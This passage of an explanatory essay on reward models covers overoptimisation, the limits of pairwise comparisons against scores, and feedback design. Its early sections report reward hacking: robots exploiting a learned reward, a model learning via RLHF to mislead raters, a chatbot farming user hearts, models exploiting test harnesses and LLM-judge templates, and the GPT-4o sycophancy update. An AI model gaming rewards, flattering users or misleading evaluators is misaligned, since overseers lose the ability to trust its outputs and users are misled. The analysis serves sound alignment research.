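Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that developers can run before training. They collect attempts from the starting policy, label the outcomes, and see whether any kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it would replace. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. The researchers predicted that training would increase wrong stacks in one of three arrangements. Their rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. The check predicted the result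 correctly in all nine of the main studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training.

They also found a fix that works in the simulator. After each attempt, a program moves every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, redraws the images, and gives them to Robometer. A robot that opened the wrong drawer then appears to have done nothing. With this change, success in the simulator rose to 31.3% and wrong-drawer failures stayed at 16.0%, nearly the same as with the true reward.

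Unlike the Atari loopholes, the wrong-drawer failures were behavior the starting policy already produced regularly. Luo and colleagues suspect that these failures were poorly covered by the reward model's training data. They recommend adding examples in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object.

### Causes that look like extrapolation error

Lambert calls overoptimisation a measurement problem, not a generalisation problem. That is true of the policy, which can earn a high proxy reward even on prompts it never trained on. But the reward model in the examples above failed to generalise, because it scored new behaviour in ways its raters would have rejected. Three other causes can produce similar behaviour.

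**Raters may be fooled or flattered.** *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) tested people who had only a few minutes to check answers to reading questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the language model was better at convincing them that its answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. If raters approve of a persuasive wrong answer, a reward model that accurately predicts their approval will reward it. More ratings of the same kind would only make the reward model repeat the raters' mistake more reliably.

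**The raters may be judging the wrong thing.** When people replaced the program as raters in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, some of the policies got worse. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rater penalised deaths, which did not lower the real score, and the policy became passive. In Pong, the rater cared more about hitting the ball than about winning points, so it was sometimes worthwhile for the policy to let the ball go and take an easy hit at the restart. This looks as strange as the endless rally, but it came from data that rewarded the wrong thing rather than from a gap in correct data.

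A chatbot experiment at Meta shows the same problem on a large scale. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a message with a heart, which happens for only about one message in a thousand. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. The team then trained new versions partly on this score and tested them on live users. The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, so the reward model correctly predicted at least the direction of the change, but separate scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

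Users often send a heart to end a conversation warmly, and the chatbot learned to close with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Hearts were a poor measure of a good answer, but users really did send them, so it would be hard to call this an extrapolation error. Users also rarely reward a refusal, so the reward model penalised the chatbot for refusing even when it should have refused.

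**The response may interfere with the scoring.** Some developers use a language model as the judge and paste each response into a template with instructions. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which specially structured text disrupted such templates, so that even a trivial model got high scores. Lambert gives a similar example from newer training methods, in which models exploit the program that runs the tests instead of solving the task. In these cases the score no longer depends on the answer's quality, so it can be wrong even if the judge would otherwise rate answers accurately.

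### Telling the causes apart

Developers can get the most useful evidence fairly cheaply by mixing the responses that scored highest late in training with ordinary ones and showing them to new raters who don't know which are which. One group of raters should work under the original instructions and time limits, and a second should have more time, relevant expertise and access to the facts.

| Cause | Would ordinary raters approve? | Would careful raters approve? | What else to check |
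|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation error | No | No | Whether the score falls after the new ratings join the training data |
| Fooled or flattered raters | Yes | No | Whether ordinary raters change their minds when they learn the facts |
| Wrong specification | Yes | Yes, if they follow the same instructions | Whether new instructions change the verdict |
| Interference with scoring | Usually not | No | Whether the score falls when the scoring program handles the response safely as plain text |

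Several causes can operate at once, and comparing the two groups of raters lets us estimate how much each contributes. Suppose the reward model predicts that raters will prefer the trained policy's responses to the starting policy's 90% of the time, but ordinary raters prefer them 60% of the time and careful raters 35%. The reward model's errors then account for 30 points of the 55-point shortfall, and the ordinary raters' errors for 25. The reward model will also make some errors on familiar responses, so the developer should measure the gap between its predictions and ordinary raters' preferences on those responses, then subtract that gap from the 30 points before attributing the rest to extrapolation.

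Few studies have done all this, but some have done part of it. In the human evaluation described in the previous section, people found the policy's later responses much worse, so the decline probably came from an error in the reward model rather than from flattery. Ibarz and colleagues separated two kinds of rater problem by adding random mistakes to their program's comparisons. Their human raters made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time. Simulated mistakes at those rates did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, so careless labelling explains part of the human raters' poor results there, and the penalty for deaths explains another part.

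The best-known case is harder to classify. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it three days later because the model would validate almost anything. When one user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model replied that this was "incredibly powerful". According to OpenAI's explanation that May, which Lambert summarises, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this overpowered the main rewards during training. The new model did well on standard tests, and users in a trial preferred it. Expert testers said that it "felt off", but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.

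In the table's terms, ordinary raters approved and careful ones had doubts. This suggests that the problem came more from flattered raters, and a decision to give their approval too much weight, than from extrapolation error. Even a reward model that predicted every thumbs-up correctly could have produced much the same update.

Extrapolation may still have made the worst replies worse. Users who like mild encouragement might not like being told they are divine, and a reward model fitted mostly to ordinary conversations could have kept predicting approval past the point where users become uncomfortable. The trial can't show whether this happened, because it measured preferences over typical conversations, where such replies were presumably rare. To find out, OpenAI would need to show the most extreme replies to a new sample of ordinary users and compare the share who give a thumbs-up with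 the share the reward model predicted.

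## What do comparisons and scores each leave undetermined?

More ratings would have exposed many of the errors described in the previous section. But no number of ratings can determine some properties of a reward function, because people would give the same ratings whatever those properties were. Which properties these are depends on whether people compare responses or score them.

### Comparisons fix only differences

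Under the Bradley–Terry model, scores of 2 and 1 give the same loss as scores of 102 and 101, because the difference is 1 in both cases. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score never changes a predicted preference.

In most datasets, people compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt's rewards can include their own arbitrary constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a proposition that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. A model could score every answer to a medical question 50 points above every poem without changing its loss.

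A real network doesn't set these levels at random, because it uses the same weights for all prompts. In the linear reward model that Liu and colleagues describe, a feature cancels out of the loss if it has the same value for both responses in every pair. A feature that marks medical questions would cancel, so the comparisons give no information about its weight. Politeness varies within pairs, so the comparisons determine its weight, which also affects how medical answers score against poems. The score gap between two prompts is therefore extrapolated from preferences within prompts.

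Theorists usually remove the ambiguity by assumption. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, require the weights of a linear reward model to sum to zero and limit their overall size. These assumptions let them prove that the estimated weights converge, but add no information about how good a medical answer is compared with a poem.

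### When the level matters

The missing reward level is mostly harmless for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time. Best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all their rewards doesn't change which one it picks. With a KL penalty, adding a constant $c$ multiplies every response's unnormalized probability by $e^{c/\beta}$, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

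A large constant can still make training noisier. Policy gradient methods raise the probability of a sampled response in proportion to its reward. With scores of 102 and 101, they strongly raise the probability of whichever response they sample, and these large updates cancel only on average. With scores of 0.5 and −0.5, they raise the probability of the better response and lower that of the worse one. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) therefore adds a constant for each prompt that brings that prompt's average reward close to zero, which helps stabilise training across prompts.

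The level matters much more when the policy chooses which states to reach. Suppose a robot picks one of two rooms and then one of two actions, and people only compare actions within the same room.

| | Kitchen, better action | Kitchen, worse action | Cellar, better action | Cellar, worse action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Reward model A | 1 | 0 | −3 | −4 |
| Reward model B | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

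Both models fit the comparisons equally well. Either model leads the robot to the better action if someone else chooses the room, but if the robot chooses, model B sends it to the cellar, where it earns 2 instead of 6. More comparisons within each room would not help. A chatbot trained on whole conversations has the same problem, since its reply influences what the user writes next.

Comparing clips of equal length creates a similar gap. If all clips last 25 steps, adding 0.1 to the reward of every step adds 2.5 to both sides of each comparison, which doesn't change the difference between them. Suppose one policy finishes its task in 20 steps and earns 3 in total, while another takes 100 steps and earns 1. With the extra 0.1 per step, they earn 5 and 11, so the slower policy now scores higher. Comparisons between clips of different lengths would reveal the error.

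Developers also run into this problem when they compare scores across prompts. If they keep the top-scoring tenth of all responses as new training data, they may keep every answer to some prompts and none to others, only because each prompt's scores include a different unknown constant. They can still compare policies by average score over a fixed set of prompts, because the constants add the same amount to every policy's average.

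### Connecting the comparisons

We can draw each response as a point and each comparison as a line between two points. If lines link A to B and B to C, the score gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C. Each separate piece of the graph has its own free constant. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that the graph is connected because otherwise the scores aren't identifiable.

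In preference datasets for language models, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so almost no comparisons are linked by a shared response. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a public chatbot ranking with 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model. A preference dataset with 33,000 prompts and one pair of responses for each would consist of 33,000 separate pairs, connected only by the network's generalisation.

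With unlimited labels, a single compared pair linking two groups of responses is enough to fix the groups' relative level. With limited labels, the estimate of that level is imprecise. Suppose 100 responses form two groups of 50, and people compare every pair within each group but only one pair across them. If people judge each pair ten times, each response takes part in about 490 comparisons within its group, but the estimated gap between the groups depends on only ten. If all the responses are about equally good, the standard error is roughly 0.09 for a response's score within its group and 0.63 for the gap between groups.

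Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case squared error for this design grows at least as fast as $d^3/n$, where $d$ is the number of items and $n$ the number of comparisons. The error grows as $d^2/n$ when people compare all possible pairs, or when they compare every item with one common item. A fixed reference response could therefore connect a dataset with few comparisons. These results assume a separate score for each item, so they don't account for what a reward model can infer from similar responses.

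Another way to connect prompts is to ask people to compare answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues argue that this also makes the labels more accurate, because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality and people judge large differences more reliably. In one of their examples, a formula gives 67.5% as the share of same-prompt pairs that raters order correctly. For pairs from different prompts, it gives 72.5% if the average quality of answers varies as much between prompts as quality varies within them.

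In their experiments, reward models trained on such pairs did better in best-of-500. The advantage was largest when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality, and mostly disappeared when they were the best and worst of ten. But best-of-500 only tests how a model ranks responses to the same prompt, so the experiments don't show whether the models learned the right score levels across prompts. The labels also came from a gold reward model. If that model was trained only on same-prompt comparisons, its training didn't determine how to compare responses to different prompts either. People may also find such comparisons hard to make, for example between a sonnet and a tax calculation.

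### Margins that keep growing

If every rater prefers A to B, the loss is 0.127 when A scores 2 points higher and 0.0067 when A scores 5 points higher. Training therefore keeps widening the gap, even though no rater said that A is much better. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that a target probability of 1 requires an infinite gap.

Disagreement among raters stops this growth. If 12 out of 100 raters prefer B, the average loss is lowest at a gap very close to 2, where it is about 0.37, and rises to about 0.61 at a gap of 5. But when each pair has only one label, a large network can fit every label with a wide margin, and only conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the gap.

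Even with many raters per pair, the score gap between two answers measures how much the raters agree, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. If 99% prefer the answer without a spelling mistake, Bradley–Terry gives it a lead of 4.6. If only 70% prefer the answer with the correct drug dose, because the rest don't notice the error, its lead is 0.85. The ratio between these gaps also depends on the assumed noise. Bradley–Terry makes the first gap 5.4 times as large as the second, while the older Thurstone model, which uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one, makes it 4.4 times as large from the same votes.

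Large gaps in reward are also hard to measure. An error of half a percentage point in the predicted preference probability changes the estimated gap by 0.02 when the probability is near 50%, but by about 0.5 when it is near 99%. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest comparing responses that are fairly close in reward, which conflicts somewhat with their argument for comparing across prompts. Shah and colleagues prove that without some limit on the true scores, the worst-case error of any estimate is infinite.

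If every reward gap doubled, a developer could double β and get the same policy, but in practice gaps grow unevenly. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of a Bradley–Terry update depends partly on how far apart the network represents the two responses. For a linear model with fixed features, one update widens the gap in proportion to the square of that distance, so a pair three times as far apart gets nine times the increase for the same prediction error. Two answers that differ by one digit in a dose may be represented much closer together than two that differ in style.

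Uneven growth can make an overrated response much more attractive to the policy. Suppose the response makes up 0.1% of the reference policy's output and β is 1. The optimal policy produces it 0.7% of the time if its score is 2 points above the rest, and 13% of the time if its score is 5 points above. Best-of-n would be unaffected, because the response ranks first either way. Scale also affects how a policy trades off performance across prompts when it uses the same weights for all of them, because prompts with wide score gaps contribute more to the average reward.

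Researchers have tried several ways to limit the margins. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) pushes the scores in each training batch to sum to zero, which discourages extreme values. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a penalty that gives the loss a minimum at a finite gap. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) gradually replaces the labels with the model's own predicted probabilities, so the scores of rarely seen responses move little. All three methods can limit the damage from extreme scores, but none measures how much better A really is.

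Asking raters how strongly they prefer a response adds information. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares two ways to use it. One subtracts the rated strength from the predicted reward gap before calculating the loss, and the other multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength. For a strong preference, rated 3, and a predicted gap of 3, the losses are 0.69 and 0.15. Both losses still fall towards zero as the gap widens, so neither determines how large the gap should be. Determining that requires using the strength to set a target probability below 1, such as 88%, which corresponds to a gap of 2.

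### An alternative that keeps only the order

Sun and colleagues question whether the gaps between a reward model's scores need to be meaningful. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so they aim only to get the order right. They train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without showing it the rival response, and use the predicted log-odds of winning as the score.

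More than 12,000 runs compared classifier-based reward models with Bradley–Terry models, using six base language models and gold reward models as judges. The classifiers generally did better in best-of-500 sampling, although Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The result may not carry over to training with a KL penalty, where the policy depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

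A classifier that outputs a response's probability of winning leaves undetermined how good the responses to a prompt are overall. Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so the responses to every prompt win half the time on average. A prompt with only terrible answers therefore gets about the same average score as one with only excellent answers.

### When both answers are bad

A rater who dislikes both responses still has to choose one, and the dataset records it as the winner. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let raters reject both. They give rejection a reward of 0, so the probability of choosing response $i$ is

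$$\frac{e^{r_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

where the sum covers all the responses on offer.

| Rewards of A and B | A beats B if the rater must choose | Chooses A | Chooses B | Rejects both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 73% | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| −1 and −2 | 73% | 24% | 9% | 67% |

The forced comparison can't distinguish the two rows, but the option to reject both responses can. With that option, a positive score means that a response is acceptable. The standard can still vary between prompts, because people tolerate small mistakes in a story that they wouldn't tolerate in a factual answer. Answers to two different prompts can therefore both score 1 without being equally good.

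Rho and Lee tested the method on a small language model that continued film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and simulated raters made the choices. As n rose from 1 to 32, the average true reward improved, but the number of prompts on which the reward model accepted a bad top-scoring continuation rose from 104 to 210 out of 1,000. Choosing the top scorer from more candidates can therefore lead a reward model to accept more bad continuations even when its zero point is known.

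To counter this, they raised the threshold with the number of draws, from 0.26 for 4 draws to 0.75 for 32, and let the system return nothing. In the best setting, this cut bad acceptances to 63 and lowered the average true reward only from 0.486 to 0.466. These results come from synthetic labels on one easy task. Rho and Lee note that raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* could mark both responses as invalid, but its developers removed those examples before training.

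### What scores fix

A grade applies to one response, so it doesn't depend on a chain of comparisons. If people give a medical answer 7 and a poem 4, a model trained with squared error learns a gap of 3 between them, although nobody compared the two. The gap doesn't keep growing during training, because predicting 9 for the medical answer would raise the loss. With enough grades for each response, the model's best prediction is their average, so grades fix both the level and the scale of its predictions wherever people gave them. People can also indicate that two answers are both bad by grading them 2 and 1.

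Scores from different raters are comparable only if the raters share one scale. Suppose one rater grades all the medical answers and another grades all the poems, and the medical rater is 2 points harsher. The grades would look the same if the raters were equally strict and the medical answers were 2 points worse. Collecting more grades with the work divided this way wouldn't resolve the ambiguity. Disconnected comparisons have the same problem, and the solution is similar. Both raters can grade some of the same responses, or responses can be assigned to raters at random.

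A fixed scale also exposes some extrapolation errors. If grades run from 1 to 10, a prediction of 14 must be wrong, and the developer can clip it to 10. Suppose the reward model predicts 14 for a worthless response that makes up 0.1% of the reference policy's output, and 7 for ordinary responses. With β = 1, the optimal policy produces the worthless response 52% of the time without clipping and 2% with it. Clipping doesn't correct the ranking, though, so best-of-n will still choose the worthless response over the ordinary ones.

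Comparisons provide no such limit, but a theorist can assume one. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) assumes that true rewards lie in a known range and clips the predicted reward differences between responses to the limits implied by that range. Under this assumption, clipping would leave the true differences unchanged because they always fall within those limits.

For responses that nobody has graded, scores determine only this range. A million grades for ordinary refusals don't determine whether a refusal written in an invented cipher should get a 2 or a 9.

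Grades also can't show which of two answers is better if both deserve a 10, no matter how many are collected, even if 80% of people would prefer the same one. Comparisons would reveal a gap of about 1.4 in log-odds. As the policy improves and more of its answers reach the top of the scale, the reward model's own errors account for more of the variation in its scores. If the average grades of typical answers have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the model's independent errors have one of 0.3, only a tenth of the variance in its scores reflects the grades. Best-of-n would then mostly select for errors. Razin and colleagues showed that policy gradient is also slow when scores differ very little.

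### Reward functions that lead to the same policy

An ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a general test. They work out which changes to the reward would not alter the data from each kind of feedback, even if the data were unlimited, and which would not alter the result of each use of the reward. A kind of feedback is good enough for a use if every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the result the same.

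One important kind of change is potential shaping, which researchers had already shown to preserve optimal policies. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. For each step from $s$ to $s'$, replace the reward $R$ with

$$R' = R + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount per step. Suppose γ is 0.9 and being near a key has a potential of 10, while all other states have 0. Approaching the key then earns an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9. Backing away on the next step costs 10, which is worth 9 after discounting, so a policy gains nothing by going back and forth. The exploitable reward model in the Atari example gave credit for approaching the key without charging for the retreat.

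The table shows what Skalse and colleagues prove about several kinds of feedback. It leaves out steps that can never occur. In the table, a trajectory begins at a starting state, and a clip can be any part of a trajectory.

| Unlimited feedback | What it leaves undetermined | Enough to find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact total reward of each trajectory | Shaping that leaves every total unchanged | Yes |
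| Noisy comparisons of trajectories | Shaping that shifts every total by the same constant | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of clips | Nothing | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | At least the scale, and in some tasks much more | Not always |

Noisy comparisons of clips determine even the constant when they include pairs of different lengths, where one clip can be empty. If someone prefers a single step to an empty clip, the reward for that step is probably positive. People almost never make such comparisons in practice, and the example of the robot and its two rooms shows what can happen without them.

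Raters who make mistakes provide more information than perfect ones if their mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model. The frequency of mistakes then reveals the size of each gap in reward, whereas perfect raters reveal only the order. The order may not be enough when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a safe action earns 4, and a gamble earns 10 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble is better, with an average of 5. A reward model that scores the safe action 6 and leaves the other outcomes at 10 and 0 keeps the same order but makes the safe action look better. Skalse and colleagues warn that the advantage of noisy raters depends on their making mistakes in exactly the way the model assumes.

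The last column also holds only if the policy stays in the environment where people gave the feedback. This matters if raters score an action by its expected outcome instead of scoring each possible outcome. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens half the time. Rewards of 1 for an open door and 0 for a stuck one give the action an average of 0.5, but so do −1 for an open door and 2 for a stuck one. In a new building where the door opens 90% of the time, the averages are 0.9 and −0.7. Skalse and colleagues prove that with this kind of feedback, the learned reward for an action can take any value wherever the new environment responds to that action differently. Scoring the two outcomes separately would remove the ambiguity.

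They also prove that combining two kinds of feedback leaves less undetermined than either kind alone if each rules out something the other doesn't. Grades and comparisons of language model responses meet this condition because grades set the overall reward level for each prompt, while comparisons can separate two answers that both earned a 10. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* trains one network on both. The grades made the comparison-based score harder to exploit on unfamiliar responses, and the comparisons improved the predicted grades enough for a 7-billion-parameter model to outperform a 70-billion-parameter baseline.

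## Should people compare or score?

With unlimited feedback, comparisons and scores differ only in what they leave undetermined about the reward. Real labelling budgets are small, so developers also need to know how often people get each kind of judgement wrong and how long each takes. Some researchers have measured accuracy on a fixed set of items. Others have trained policies on each kind of feedback and measured the policies' true reward. The second test is rarer but more informative about resistance to optimisation, because optimising a policy can expose mistakes that a fixed set may not contain.

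### Seven tasks with human raters

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each experiment had 100 participants, each randomly given one of two versions of a task. The scoring version asked for numbers, such as the distance between two cities. The comparing version showed the same questions in pairs and asked which had the larger answer. To measure both versions on one scale, the researchers converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger and counted a tie as half an error.

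| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
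| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for those two tasks the figures measure how often people disagreed with each other. Comparing produced fewer errors in all seven tasks, though the gap for taglines was only two points. It was also faster in every task, but the comparing version grouped questions into pairs and may have needed fewer answers.

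These results don't conflict with the data processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing data can't add information about the thing measured. A direct comparison is a new measurement, not a calculation from existing scores. If people compared two items by privately scoring each one and reporting which scored higher, their comparisons could never be more accurate than those scores. But someone with no idea how many miles separate New York from Chicago can still be sure that Los Angeles is further from New York. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, later built a formal test of whether people's direct comparisons differ from comparisons calculated from their scores, and found a statistically significant difference.

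### How accurate does a comparison have to be?

A comparison gives only one bit of information, so it has to be more reliable than scores to be as useful. Suppose two responses are almost equally good, and a rater's impression of the gap between them includes normally distributed noise. If we learn only which response the rater prefers, we get $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of the information about the true gap that the full impression would give. One comparison therefore gives more information than two scores if its noise variance is below 64% of the noise variance in the difference between the scores.

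Comparisons are less informative when one response is much better than the other, because nearly every rater then chooses the same one. If the gap in quality is twice the standard deviation of the noise in the difference between the two scores, a comparison gives only 13% of the information that scoring both responses would.

In 2014, Shah and colleagues proved that, with enough labels spread evenly over the items, adding labels reduces the error at the same rate for comparisons and scores. They extended this result to a wider class of comparison models in 2015. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on the noise in each label, not on the size of the project. The 2014 theorem doesn't give a usable threshold for that noise, because its upper and lower limits on the error of comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000. The practical rule is to collect a few labels of each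 kind on items with known answers, estimate the noise, and choose comparisons if their noise is low enough.

The team also pooled the labels of five people at a time to estimate the actual quantities in three of the tasks. Comparisons had half the squared error of scores for city distances (0.17 against 0.33) and somewhat less for piano notes (0.44 against 0.51). Scores had slightly less error on spelling (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference is far smaller than the variation between repeated samples of raters. Scoring the spelling task also took 3.6 times as long, so for the same wages comparisons would probably have been more accurate there too. Comparisons gave the better ranking in all three tasks, and best-of-n uses only the ranking.

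This is good evidence that people compare more accurately than they score. But all of it concerns fixed items, and few of the tasks resemble judging a page of text.

### Strict raters, lenient raters and drift

Scores become misleading when some raters are stricter than others, as in the previous section, and also when the same rater becomes more lenient over time. Suppose a rater grades an old policy's responses in January and a new policy's in March, and becomes half a point more generous in between. If the new responses are really 0.2 points worse, the rater will score them 0.3 points higher. A reward model trained on these scores may learn to favour whatever distinguishes the new policy's responses, and the next round of training will then produce more of it.

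In a comparison, the same person judges both responses at the same time, so the rater's strictness cancels out. With scores, having raters grade some of the same responses can show how their strictness differs, and having each rater regrade some of those responses at regular intervals can show whether it drifts over time.

Comparisons also have biases. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The order may have influenced them, although stronger models may also have written more of the second responses. Randomising the order stops such a bias from favouring one policy.

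Raters also disagree about comparisons more than cleaned datasets suggest. The same project had three to five people rate which response in each pair was better and by how much. Their agreement was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.84 after the developers kept only the three most similar judgements per pair and removed pairs on which even those three differed widely. Removing pairs with no clear winner raised it to 0.88. The earlier helpfulness scores had an agreement of 0.79, which the comparisons exceeded only after this filtering, so these figures don't show that comparing was easier.

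### Training policies on comparisons and scores

Comparisons can work better than scores even when the feedback contains no human error. Christiano and colleagues used a program to generate perfect feedback from the true reward. They trained reward models to predict either which of two clips had the higher total reward or the exact total for each clip. On the simulated robots, comparisons led to much better policies, even though exact totals contain more information.

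This is probably because rewards varied greatly in size, which makes squared error hard to work with. Predicting 90 for a clip worth 100 gives a loss of 100, while predicting 2 for a clip worth 1 gives a loss of only 1. A few extreme clips therefore dominate the loss, and the network can leave ordinary ones in the wrong order. In the Atari experiments, the researchers clipped the rewards so that the network in effect predicted only their sign. The two kinds of feedback then gave noticeably different results in individual games, but neither was consistently better.

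This experiment measured the true reward of trained policies, so its results are more relevant than accuracy on fixed clips. However, the reward model kept receiving new labels during training, which would have corrected some of its mistakes. The robot result also may not apply to grades from 1 to 10, which have no extreme values.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested frozen reward models. They simulated six kinds of feedback in ten robot and driving environments:

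- ratings of clips from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two clips
- demonstrations by an expert policy
- corrections, in which an expert policy improves on a clip
- descriptions, which give the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons of two such groups

For each kind of feedback, the researchers fitted a reward model to 10,000 examples, then trained a policy against it and measured the true reward. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons in many environments. Descriptions and comparisons of groups usually did best, though they would be hard to collect from people. The correlation between a reward model's scores and the true reward was a poor predictor of how well the trained policy performed. The policy for a four-legged robot did poorly despite a high correlation, while the policy for a humanoid robot performed almost as well as the expert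 despite a lower one.

These experiments test resistance to optimisation, but the simulation removes the main advantage of comparisons. The researchers imitated human error by adding noise to the underlying rewards, then calculated the comparisons from the noisy values. This assumes that people compare by scoring first, which the Mechanical Turk experiments contradict. The clips also came from many stages of expert training, so they covered good behaviour much better than a typical dataset would.

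Metz and colleagues also tried averaging the six reward models. The average matched the best single kind of feedback for one running robot but was no better than a typical single kind for a two-legged walker, so combining feedback doesn't always help.

### The same responses, scored and compared

*HelpSteer2-Preference* provides the most direct test of scoring against comparing for language models. Its raters first scored two responses to a prompt, then said which was better and by how much. The developers trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind of label and tested them on the original RewardBench.

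| Training labels | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Scores first, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7% |
| Comparisons weighted by strength first, then scores | 92.2% |

Scores and comparisons worked about equally well when the comparisons included how strongly raters preferred one response. But the two kinds of label weren't independent, because each rater had scored both responses before comparing them. The results are also accuracies on fixed data, from a benchmark whose results correlated negatively with voters' ratings of trained policies in the experiment by Frick and colleagues. We can therefore infer almost nothing from a difference of 0.3 points about which reward model a policy would exploit sooner.

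The comparisons added information. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. When the developers converted the scores into comparisons and used these for the second stage of training, accuracy was 92.9%, slightly below that of the model trained on scores alone.

A small test with trained policies supports the same conclusion. The developers used DPO to train one policy on the direct comparisons and another on comparisons calculated from the scores. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rates were 40.4% for the first policy, 32.6% for the second and 38.1% for the starting model. The direct comparisons were better training data than the converted scores, but this doesn't show that they are better than scores used without conversion. The developers also reported only the best saved version of each policy, so the results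 don't show whether performance later declined.

### The case for asking how much better

In comparisons, every improvement counts as one win, however much it matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that this can make it impossible to choose the right policy. Suppose policy A corrects a dangerous medical answer, while policy B improves the style of two other answers. B wins two of the three comparisons, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and each style improvement is worth 0.2, A is better by 99.6.

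A second developer might agree with the first about which response is better for each prompt but care far more about style. Both developers would supply identical comparisons, so any training algorithm would choose the same policy for both, and that policy must be the wrong choice for one of them. Therefore, no algorithm that relies only on such comparisons can always find the most preferred policy.

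The theorem has limits. If a single policy could make all three improvements, there would be no trade-off to resolve. Whitfill and Slocum argue that training does involve trade-offs, because the loss on 27 of 100 held-out examples rose above its starting value during a DPO run. Disagreement among raters also provides some evidence of how strong a preference is, but the previous section showed that this evidence is unreliable. Finally, the theorem covers only comparisons between two responses to one prompt. A developer could get the missing information from another kind of comparison, by asking which of two improvements is more important.

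Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five raters made over 25,000 of these judgements, without actually paying. One rater valued an explanation of data structures at 6.34 when the alternative was the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". A slightly more formal definition of "nuclear family" was valued at only 0.13. The researchers divided each rater's amounts by their standard deviation to adjust for some raters naming larger amounts than others. The raters estimated that naming an amount added 6% to 10% to the time they spent on each pair.

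The team then trained one model with ordinary DPO and another with a version that minimizes the squared error between the reward gap and the amount. On held-out pairs, the second model's error in predicting the amounts was 55.92% lower. Some of this advantage may reflect a difference in units, because ordinary DPO is not trained on the amounts. The figure also measures accuracy only on fixed data.

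These judgements are still relative because an amount measures the gap between two responses without setting an absolute zero. The robot in the previous section therefore could not use amounts that compare actions within each room to decide which room to enter.

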